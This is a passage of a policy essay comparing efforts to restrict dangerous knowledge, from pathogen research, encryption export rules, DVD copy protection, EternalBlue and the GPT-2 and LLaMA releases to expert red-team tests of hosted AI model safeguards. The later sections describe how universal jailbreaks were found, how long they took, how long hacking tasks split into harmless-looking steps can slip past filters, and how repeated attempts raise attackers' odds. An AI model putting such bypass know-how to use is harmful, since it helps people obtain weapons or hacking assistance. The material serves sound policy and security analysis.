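A virus copies itself, so controls on pathogens can't rely on a material as scarce as enriched uranium. Governments first concentrated on publications. In 2004 the United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on research that could be misused. The following year, government scientists reconstructed the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) recounts that the board quickly supported publication, with little public debate. Once the method was published, anyone with the skill and the laboratory could repeat it.

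The next case was much more contentious. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The virus didn't spread between humans, but both teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. In December the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the work, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. This was only advice, since the board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

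After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, partly because it had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international system for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published one of the papers on May 2, about five months after the board's vote.

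The board had wanted something like the verified access that AI developers can offer, which gives full answers to flu researchers but not to strangers. It had no system for delivering information this way. A developer that hosts its own model already has one, but it still has to decide who counts as a flu researcher.

Smallpox seemed easier to restrict because the world's known stocks are in two secure places, one in Russia and one in the United States. But in January 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta reported building horsepox, a related virus that doesn't threaten humans, from synthetic DNA. News reports put the cost at about $100,000, and *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) describes the company funding as modest. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans, two of the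 scientists, acknowledge that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce smallpox, and that locking up the stocks no longer secures the virus.

Scientists disagreed about how much difference the paper itself made. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argues that the paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, without benefits that would justify this. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018), who had edited the paper for the journal, sees no major change in the likelihood of anyone recreating smallpox. The effect probably depends on the reader, since leading virologists may have learned little from the paper, while less able scientists, in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", may have learned a lot.

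Koblentz also considers the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. If he is right, the time to question whether the experiment was worth doing was before it began.

### From papers to DNA orders and laboratories

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence still needs the DNA. Laboratories usually buy it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check the customer's identity. The US government issued guidance on this in 2010, before the H5N1 dispute, so the change from restricting papers to restricting materials was gradual. Screening can still work after a paper is published, but only if nearly every seller takes part, which gets harder to arrange as DNA-making equipment becomes cheaper.

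Laboratories are the other place to intervene. When a paper reaches a journal, the result already exists and a number of people have seen it. A funder or a university can review the experiment before anyone begins, and refuse it or require a more secure laboratory. Researchers can also stop by agreement. During the H5N1 dispute, 40 flu researchers started a moratorium that lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

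These controls have gaps too. An American company paid for the horsepox work and a Canadian university carried it out, so a review attached to US government grants would probably not have covered it. Inglesby wants stronger oversight and a new norm for all experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic.

### The trouble with famous cases

Averaging these cases would be risky because there are only a few, and people remember them because something went wrong or there was a public fight. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* treats H5N1 as exceptional. If a government kept a discovery secret and nobody else ever found it, historians might not know there was anything to study, so the famous cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

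Secrecy also limits the evidence about the cases that historians know of. American censors removed even the physicists' list of published sources from the Nth Country reports. Laufer warns that nobody knows the full extent of Khan's dealings, and gives only approximate dates for many of the transfers.

Causes are also hard to separate. The Soviet Union had spies, captured German specialists, the Smyth Report and a dictator who would sacrifice almost anything for the bomb. Smyth thought it impossible to work out how much published information or spying had contributed. The small number of nuclear powers fits both Acton's explanation, that the technology is hard to get, and Kemp's, that most governments don't want the weapons. The difference matters for AI controls because export rules can make a technology harder to get but do little to reduce demand for it.

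### Chips, uranium and copies

The obvious AI counterpart to fissile material is the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers to train advanced models. Only a few companies can make the best ones, governments can restrict their export, and a building full of them uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. A country that knows how to train a leading model but can't get the chips is in a similar position to the Nth Country physicists, who had a design but no plutonium.

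The comparison fails once a model has been trained. Every new bomb needs more fissile material, but a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Even with Khan's blueprints, Pakistan had ten years of work to do. A thief who took the weights of a leading model would have the finished product and would need chips only to run it. Inspectors can notice missing uranium, but they would have trouble detecting the theft of a model because copying a file leaves the original in place.

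The amount of material needed for a bomb is fairly stable, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so an export restriction on chips would lose effectiveness much faster than one on uranium.

Libya's experience suggests a more hopeful comparison, since it owned the equipment but couldn't use it. Montgomery expects similar obstacles with digital technologies, because organisations need skills and suitable systems to benefit from a new tool. This seems right for an army that wants to build AI into its weapons, but it is less reassuring about a person who downloads a model, because the model comes ready to use and can explain much of what its user doesn't know.

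In some ways weights are more like a virus. Governments could lock up the known stocks of smallpox, but a single escaped sample could multiply, and the Alberta team showed that others might not need a sample at all. With pathogens, the DNA seller is still a point of control. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a company that rents out computing power, which could refuse a suspicious customer but would never see a copy running on somebody's own machines. For that problem, the history of freely copied software, such as encryption programs and leaked hacking tools, is a better guide than uranium or smallpox.

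## Historical cases: encryption, copy protection, leaked hacking tools and early AI models

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. PGP was soon on the internet, and people in other countries had copies before the government could act.

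### Encryption and the export rules

The first version of PGP had a weak cipher. In September 1992, Zimmermann and volunteers, several of them outside the United States, released a second version that used a Swiss cipher instead. From then on, American export rules restricted software that people abroad already had and had helped write.

The government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's code as a book. The export rules covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper, so anyone could legally mail the book abroad, where others could type or scan the code back into a computer.

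The rules worked better on companies, which had to comply with licence requirements to keep selling their products. From 1992 a company could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10^26 times as many 128-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations and two larger computers took eight days to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser. Netscape had a stronger version for Americans, but it was such a nuisance to get that most Americans used the weak one too.

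The restriction therefore failed to stop people who sought out strong encryption, but it kept weak encryption as the default for everyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, probably benefited a lot from that, though nobody outside the agency can say how much.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the US government's encryption rules in court in 1995. The government had told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before he could publish an encryption program online. In April 1996 a federal judge held that computer code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, but then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they heard it, which gave Bernstein most of what he wanted without a final ruling.

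The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, and the department let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the remaining limits on retail and freely published software, eight and a half years after the release of the encryption program PGP. In 2026 the US government again turned to export controls, for an AI model called Claude Fable 5.

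Fifteen years after the export rules ended, they still put ordinary users at risk, including the Americans they were supposed to protect. Many websites and browsers still supported weak export-grade keys so that they could connect to old software. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker on the same network make a modern browser and a website use one of these keys. Breaking the key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. A similar flaw, Logjam, followed in May and affected about 8% of the million most popular web domains. There is little public evidence that criminals used either flaw before software makers fixed them.

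Publishing a deliberately weakened AI model is different, since a model that is bad at hacking doesn't make its user easier to hack. The risk would be more similar if defenders had to rely on the weakened version while attackers got the full one elsewhere.

### DVDs and the keys inside every player

The DVD system, introduced in 1996, also used a 40-bit key. Film studios encrypted the discs, and licensed players contained the secrets needed to decrypt them. In September 1999 a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, worked out how the players decrypted discs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002). He and two others used this to write DeCSS, a program for copying DVDs. Eight studios sued people who had posted it, and in 2000 a federal court in New York (S.D.N.Y.) barred the defendants from posting it. The order did not remove the copies other people had. The studios also had no practical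 way to change the encryption on discs and players already sold, so they could not restore the protection, which had lasted three years.

The industry designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for high-definition discs so that it could restore protection after a leak. If someone extracted and published a player's keys, the licensing authority could revoke them, and new discs wouldn't play on that player until its owner installed an update. Old discs would stay exposed, but the studios could still protect new releases.

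Revoking the first player key took months. The key appeared online in February 2007, and the discs that revoked it were due in shops on May 22. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), attributes part of the delay to the authority's promise to give manufacturers 90 days' notice. SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had apparently extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority revoked the others. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported on May 17 that SlySoft's program could already copy the new discs, five days before they were due in shops.

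The later versions had mixed results:

| AACS version | First discs on sale | First publicly known bypass | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 13, 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | Not at all |
| 7 | April 2008 | April 11, 2008 | A few days at most |
| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About September 3, 2008 | March 20, 2009 | 6½ months |
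| 12 | October 9, 2008 | April 6, 2009 | 6 months |

The first row slightly overstates how long the protection lasted, because hackers were unlocking individual films by late December 2006. For version 7, Engadget's *SlySoft stays one step ahead of AACS* (2008) put the discs' release at the end of April, which would mean that SlySoft had again broken the protection before the discs came out. The dates in the last two rows are when hobbyists announced success on a public forum. SlySoft may have been copying the same discs for months by then, so these rows may not show a real recovery. BD+, a separate layer of protection on Blu-ray discs, lasted from the summer of 2007 until March 2008, and SlySoft broke its third version within about a month, according to TechSpot.

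Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) predicted that the contest would favour attackers. Issuing new keys was quick, but player makers also had to rearrange their software each time so that attackers couldn't repeat their last analysis. The attackers kept everything they had learned, and each success unlocked every disc sold up to then.

Princeton CITP's *AACS* models the contest with two numbers. C is the average time attackers need to break another player, and L is roughly the time in which a disc earns most of its money. If both sides act optimally, the studios keep about C/(C + L) of the value that perfect protection would give them. If breaking a player takes 3 weeks and L is 12 weeks, the studios keep 20%. If it takes 36 weeks, they keep 75%. The post's guess was that C would be a matter of weeks and L of months, which would leave the studios with a small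 share. Under this model, protection that always fails eventually can still be worth having if it lasts through most of the period in which it matters. The licensing authority was still issuing new versions in 2022, so the industry presumably thought the system was worthwhile.

The authority also tried to suppress a leaked key, a number only 32 characters long. In the spring of 2007 it sent legal demands to websites, including the news site Digg. Digg deleted posts containing the key, but its users responded by posting it widely, and within days almost 700,000 web pages displayed it. As with the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, the attempt to stop publication spread the secret further than the original publisher had.

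### Why a hosted service is different

An AACS player has to contain the decryption keys to play a film. Its owner can examine it at home for as long as they like, and the licensing authority won't know until the keys appear online. A hosted AI model's classifiers stay on the developer's servers, so an attacker can only send requests and look at the responses.

Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, compares AACS-protected discs with satellite television, where revoking keys had worked well. A satellite company loses almost nothing by changing its keys, because its only "inventory" is the signal on its way to subscribers, and it can send paying customers new hardware. Someone with an illegal decoder needs a constant supply of new keys and can't retrieve last month's programmes. But a film on a disc is still worth copying a year later, so Metzger thought even one leaked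 key every couple of months would destroy the system.

A hosted model is mostly like satellite television, but attack code that someone has already obtained from it is more like a disc, because the code stays useful after the developer fixes the safeguard. An attacker who knows several ways past a hosted model's safeguard can also be patient, as SlySoft was, and use one while saving the rest for after the fix.

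The refusals trained into an open-weight model resemble the decryption keys in a disc player, but they are harder to defend. Revoking an AACS key worked only because customers wanted to play new films, and new discs could be made unplayable with the revoked key. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer, so the developer has nothing comparable to withhold.

### EternalBlue: the fix came first

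The NSA also looks for software flaws that it can use for spying. One of its tools, EternalBlue, broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the way they share files. The agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for several years, reportedly more than five. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that it had apparently obtained from the NSA. The agency then reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on March 14, 2017.

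The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, a month after the fix was released. Within weeks, attackers had used the leaked tools to install a backdoor called DoublePulsar on more than 200,000 computers, which showed that many people hadn't installed the update. On May 12 WannaCry, a program that locked up a computer's files and demanded payment, began spreading between unpatched machines, and it infected more than 300,000. NotPetya, which looked similar but mainly destroyed data, followed on June 27. Computer owners had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya.

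WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to patch. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Hospitals often have reasons to patch slowly, such as scanners that depend on a particular version of Windows, but Microsoft's March update fixed the flaw that WannaCry used to spread.

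Ordinary customers still using Windows XP had no fix before WannaCry struck, because Microsoft had stopped supporting them in 2014 and released the fix to everyone only after the attack. But nearly all the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a fix had been available since March. A British researcher also limited the damage on the first day by registering a web address that WannaCry checked before spreading, which happened to switch most copies off. NotPetya had no such switch.

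Patching protected less well against NotPetya. The malware first reached many companies through an infected update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a network it could spread using stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones. When stolen passwords work across a network, the risk can be much greater than the share of unpatched computers suggests. The shipping company Maersk put its losses from NotPetya at up to $300 million.

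The month's delay between the fix and the leak was useful because there was a specific repair, and anyone who installed it was much safer. The years of secrecy before that are harder to defend. The NSA got intelligence from the flaw, by some accounts a great deal, but every Windows user was exposed to anyone else who found the flaw or stole the tool. When the tool leaked, defenders had weeks to do work they could have started years earlier. An earlier fix would not have reached everyone either, since some people never update, but many of them would have replaced their computers by 2017 with new ones that included it.

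In 2017, attackers needed a ready-made tool from an intelligence agency to do this much harm so soon after a fix was released. AI models have since made it easier to build an attack from the fix.

### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), in November. It hoped to study each version before releasing the next.

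In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, became the first to publish weights for a model the same size as GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model from another research group. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they collected web pages from the same kind of Reddit links that OpenAI had used. Their model's scores were similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tested. Four years later, their substitute dataset was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

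The students argued that releasing their model did little harm because many others could do the same, and that language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Shevlane and Dafoe reject arguments of the first kind. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Most of them kept their versions private, but a release by one group was enough to end the restriction.

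OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to understand the problem better, but they did not produce an adequate defence. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the average rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested four ideologies and showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use on its own. It had earlier suggested that a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or more.

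OpenAI also watched online forums for misuse. It found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam, but most seemed to know little about the technology, and the talk died down after the publicity around the launch. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, warn that this kind of monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. They also concede that keeping the full model secret was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described it and released a smaller one, because a motivated group could replicate it.

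The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. In November, more than two months after the Brown model became free to download, OpenAI still saw little misuse, most likely because GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals. Larger models were also public by then. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, partly to give other developers a test case.

The staged release of GPT-2 mostly showed how hard it is to coordinate. Before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories were close to similar models, and afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far the replications had got. It had to negotiate a separate agreement with each partner that wanted the full model. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for several models, and point out that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely.

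### LLaMA: one week

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies, but people were already adapting the models to run on ordinary equipment, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. One programmer ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Another turned it into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech, and said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process had failed in his case, regardless of the leak.

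In June two US senators wrote to Meta to complain that its vetting seemed minimal, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Better vetting would have helped, but probably not for long. Suppose each approved researcher has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness. With four recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4%. With 1,000 it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with only a few partners, sometimes through an interface that kept the weights on OpenAI's servers, and nobody leaked it. But Meta wanted to reach far more researchers than that kind of access allows.

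Fortune (2023) reported that the leak revived an argument about openness. Supporters of open models wanted more people to be able to find the models' flaws, while critics thought publication would help people who wanted to manipulate them. No disaster occurred that gave either side a clear lesson. In July 2023 Meta moved towards openness by releasing the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

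Shortly before the leak, Solaiman wrote that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. By that standard, the one-week restriction on LLaMA was too short to be useful.

### Comparing the intervals

The intervals in these cases measure different things, so their average would mean very little. The eight and a half years for encryption are how long the US government kept its main restrictions after PGP came out, not how long foreigners went without it. The three years for DVDs are the time until a determined teenager tried to break the copy protection. The interval for GPT-2 ended when others built an equivalent model. The one for LLaMA ended when a single recipient was careless or disloyal, which had nothing to do with how hard the model was to make.

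Like the nuclear and biological cases, these cases probably overrepresent failures. Anyone who studied EternalBlue in 2015 would have thought it had been kept secret successfully.

| Case | Restriction or head start began | What ended it | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | June 1991, under existing export rules | Copies spread abroad at once; government lifted most limits in January 2000 | Almost none for PGP; 8½ years for the rules | Failure against determined users |
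| Export-grade encryption | 1992, with quick approval for 40-bit keys | Rules relaxed in 1996 and 2000; FREAK and Logjam appeared in 2015 | 8 years in force, 15 more of leftover risk | Some delay for ordinary products, and harm from the restriction itself |
| DVD protection | 1996 | Johansen's work in September 1999 | 3 years | Delay, then permanent failure |
| AACS | April 2006 | Repeated key leaks from February 2007 | 10 months at first, then from nothing to 6½ months | Mostly failure, with some possible delay |
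| NSA secrecy about EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier, by press accounts | Microsoft's fix in March 2017 and the leak in April | About 5 years | Harm from the restriction itself, against an unknown gain in intelligence |
| Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue | March 14, 2017 | WannaCry on May 12 and NotPetya on June 27 | 59 and 105 days | Useful delay for those who installed it |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The Brown replication in August 2019 | 6 months | Useful for research, with little sign that it prevented harm |
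| LLaMA | February 24, 2023 | Leak on 4chan in early March | 1 week | Failure |

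## Tests of safeguards on hosted models

An attacker can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers and safeguards. To estimate how much protection this gives, developers and governments ask experts to pose as attackers, and record how long they take to get past the safeguards.

### How the tests work

Testers start with a list of requests that the model should refuse, such as detailed questions about making a biological weapon. AISI looks for a universal jailbreak that works reliably, not just once, and gets answers about as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. The main result is the number of hours an expert needed to find one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric".

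*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's more formal grading method. The company pays outside testers to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, an AI model lists the points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counts if it covers at least half as many of those points as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five questions, and the most serious jailbreaks work on all eight.

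Grading the answers matters because a jailbreak can make a model less capable, and an attacker gains little from a confident but wrong recipe. When Anthropic's researchers applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two scores suggests that a good jailbreak might preserve most of the model's ability.

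### From ten minutes to seven hours

The universal jailbreaks that AISI had found in every system by December 2025 took very different amounts of work. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes because a public jailbreak still worked. The second took more than seven hours because the expert had to invent a new one. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

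This fortyfold improvement was between only two systems, on one of the best-defended subjects. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

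AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, although some researchers had hoped that smarter models would recognise what an attacker was doing. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked many models, AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on a science test. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The money and effort a developer had put into safeguards mattered more, as did the models and subjects it had chosen to protect. A government therefore can't assume that next year's models will be harder to misuse just because they are more capable.

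### Results in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic reported much better results for a new set of classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. In 695,000 attempts on an older version, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, including four that worked on every question.

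The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12% of the time they would have produced one or none by chance. The results also depend on who does the testing. In 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version, Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all the questions, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

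In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes this as the start of a period when jailbreaks are easier to find.

In April, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model uses software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified from its other outside tests. This is reassuring about known attacks, but it is little evidence of whether experts could find new ones with similar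 effort.

The pattern apparently continued with GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's blog post, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. According to the post, the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. If so, they did not cause the kind of quality loss that Anthropic measured with Opus 4.

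In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model that only selected partners could use. In a test of attacks on a simplified version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's classifiers block a hacking request, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, so an attacker who bypasses the classifiers gains roughly the difference in capability between the two models.

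In its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models, Anthropic said it expected their safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it didn't promise that they were perfect. The table shows the main results from outside testers before or around the launch.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions, including how to find and exploit software flaws |
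| AISI | About two more days | Several steps of an attack sometimes worked, but long tasks did not work reliably from start to finish |
| Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | A working attack on Firefox; other jailbreaks for simpler tasks |
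| Trajectory Labs | About five days using AISI's automated technique | No universal jailbreak, but some answers to single questions |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours trying to create ransomware | No jailbreak |

AISI warned that the time it took to jailbreak Fable 5 shouldn't be used to compare the model with others, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The results of "a few hours" for Fable 5 and six hours for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak. AISI was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic released it.

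The bug bounties, which paid people for successful jailbreaks, had different weaknesses. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Those in the public competition, like most of the other outside testers, attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Anthropic partly made up for these limits with an automated attacker that could go back and try again. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7 under their usual safeguards.

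Trajectory Labs' results from five days of using the automated technique also complicate CNAS's view. The technique may have made jailbreaks easier to find in general, but it didn't quickly produce a universal jailbreak against these safeguards.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested a much wider range of harm, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Three AI judges voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study found that the overall figures understate the remaining weakness, because an average over thousands of requests can hide a category in which attacks often work.

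In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This doesn't rule out less serious ones, and Anthropic was still drafting the severity scale with its partners in the summer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% isn't the failure rate of the whole system, because OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and as of October 26 AISI's blog listed no separate test of either model's safeguards.

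### Why patching never finishes

Developers train a classifier on examples they have labelled harmful or harmless, which produces a boundary between the two groups. They can't collect an example of everything a user might write, so the boundary is only an approximation. CNAS concludes that there will always be ways past the boundary, although developers can make them very hard to find.

Anthropic retrained its classifier after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Such retraining corrects the classifier's errors on the reported attack and similar ones, but may leave errors elsewhere. Attackers also improve. Davies says AISI's testers have developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

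A developer could also block requests that resemble known attacks much less closely, but this would block more legitimate work. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A narrow filter blocks 5,000 requests, including 95 of the malicious ones. A wider filter blocks 40,000, including 99 of the malicious ones. The wider filter stops four more attacks but also blocks about 35,000 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the four attackers want help with a pandemic virus, but it would be much harder to justify if they want to deface a website.

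These numbers are invented, but developers have faced similar choices. In February 2025, Anthropic described an early prototype of its classifiers that withstood thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests. The next version refused an extra 0.38% of requests, and the January 2026 system flagged 0.05%. Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier the developer still has to choose how cautious to be. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wide margin for it, knowing that this would block some harmless work.

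Choosing what to block is easier in biology than in computer security. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas programmers look for flaws in software every day. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, but let Opus 5 users look for flaws in source code. It later made the same exception for Fable 5.1.

Filters would have some limits even with unlimited training data. If 50 people send exactly the same question about a software flaw and one of them is a thief, a filter whose only input is the question must either block all 50, including 49 legitimate users, or help the thief.

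Developers therefore also use information about the user. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks users' identities before giving them help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. Advisers to OpenAI wanted much of this help to stay available without special approval to people testing their own systems or open-source programs, but a filter can't easily identify who owns a system either.

A filter that checks a long hacking task one step at a time may also miss its overall purpose, because each step can look like ordinary programming. OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at using information from several conversations. However, checking more context takes more computing power, and a developer has to check all its traffic. In Anthropic's January system, a first check that uses little computing power sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger one, so attacks that the first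 check misses don't reach the second.

For the same reason, the classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. AISI points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its safeguards don't improve too, because the model can understand things that a weaker classifier can't. A developer could use a classifier as capable as the model, but every answer would cost a lot more.

### When attackers keep trying

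Even a very good filter is weak against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. With a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, the attacker reaches 95% after about 3,000 attempts, which a computer can send in an afternoon if nobody stops it.

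Real attempts aren't independent, so the true probability can be much lower or much higher. Suppose that one attacker in 100 knows a jailbreak that always works, and the other 99 keep repeating methods that fail. If each attacker makes 100 attempts, the filter still stops 99% of all attempts, but an attacker chosen at random has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 63% calculated for independent attempts.

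Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula suggests. The expert who jailbroke GPT-5.5 presumably failed many times in the first six hours, but then had a method that worked on the whole list of requests. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, their chances of getting past the filter no longer match its average success rate. They can also share the method with others, who then don't have to spend six hours finding it.

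Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The probability of success before a ban is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%. To reach the 63% from the first example, an attacker would need 10 or 11 accounts. Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how hard accounts are to get. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so bans might barely slow a well-funded group. They would be a much greater obstacle if an attacker had to show a passport for each account.

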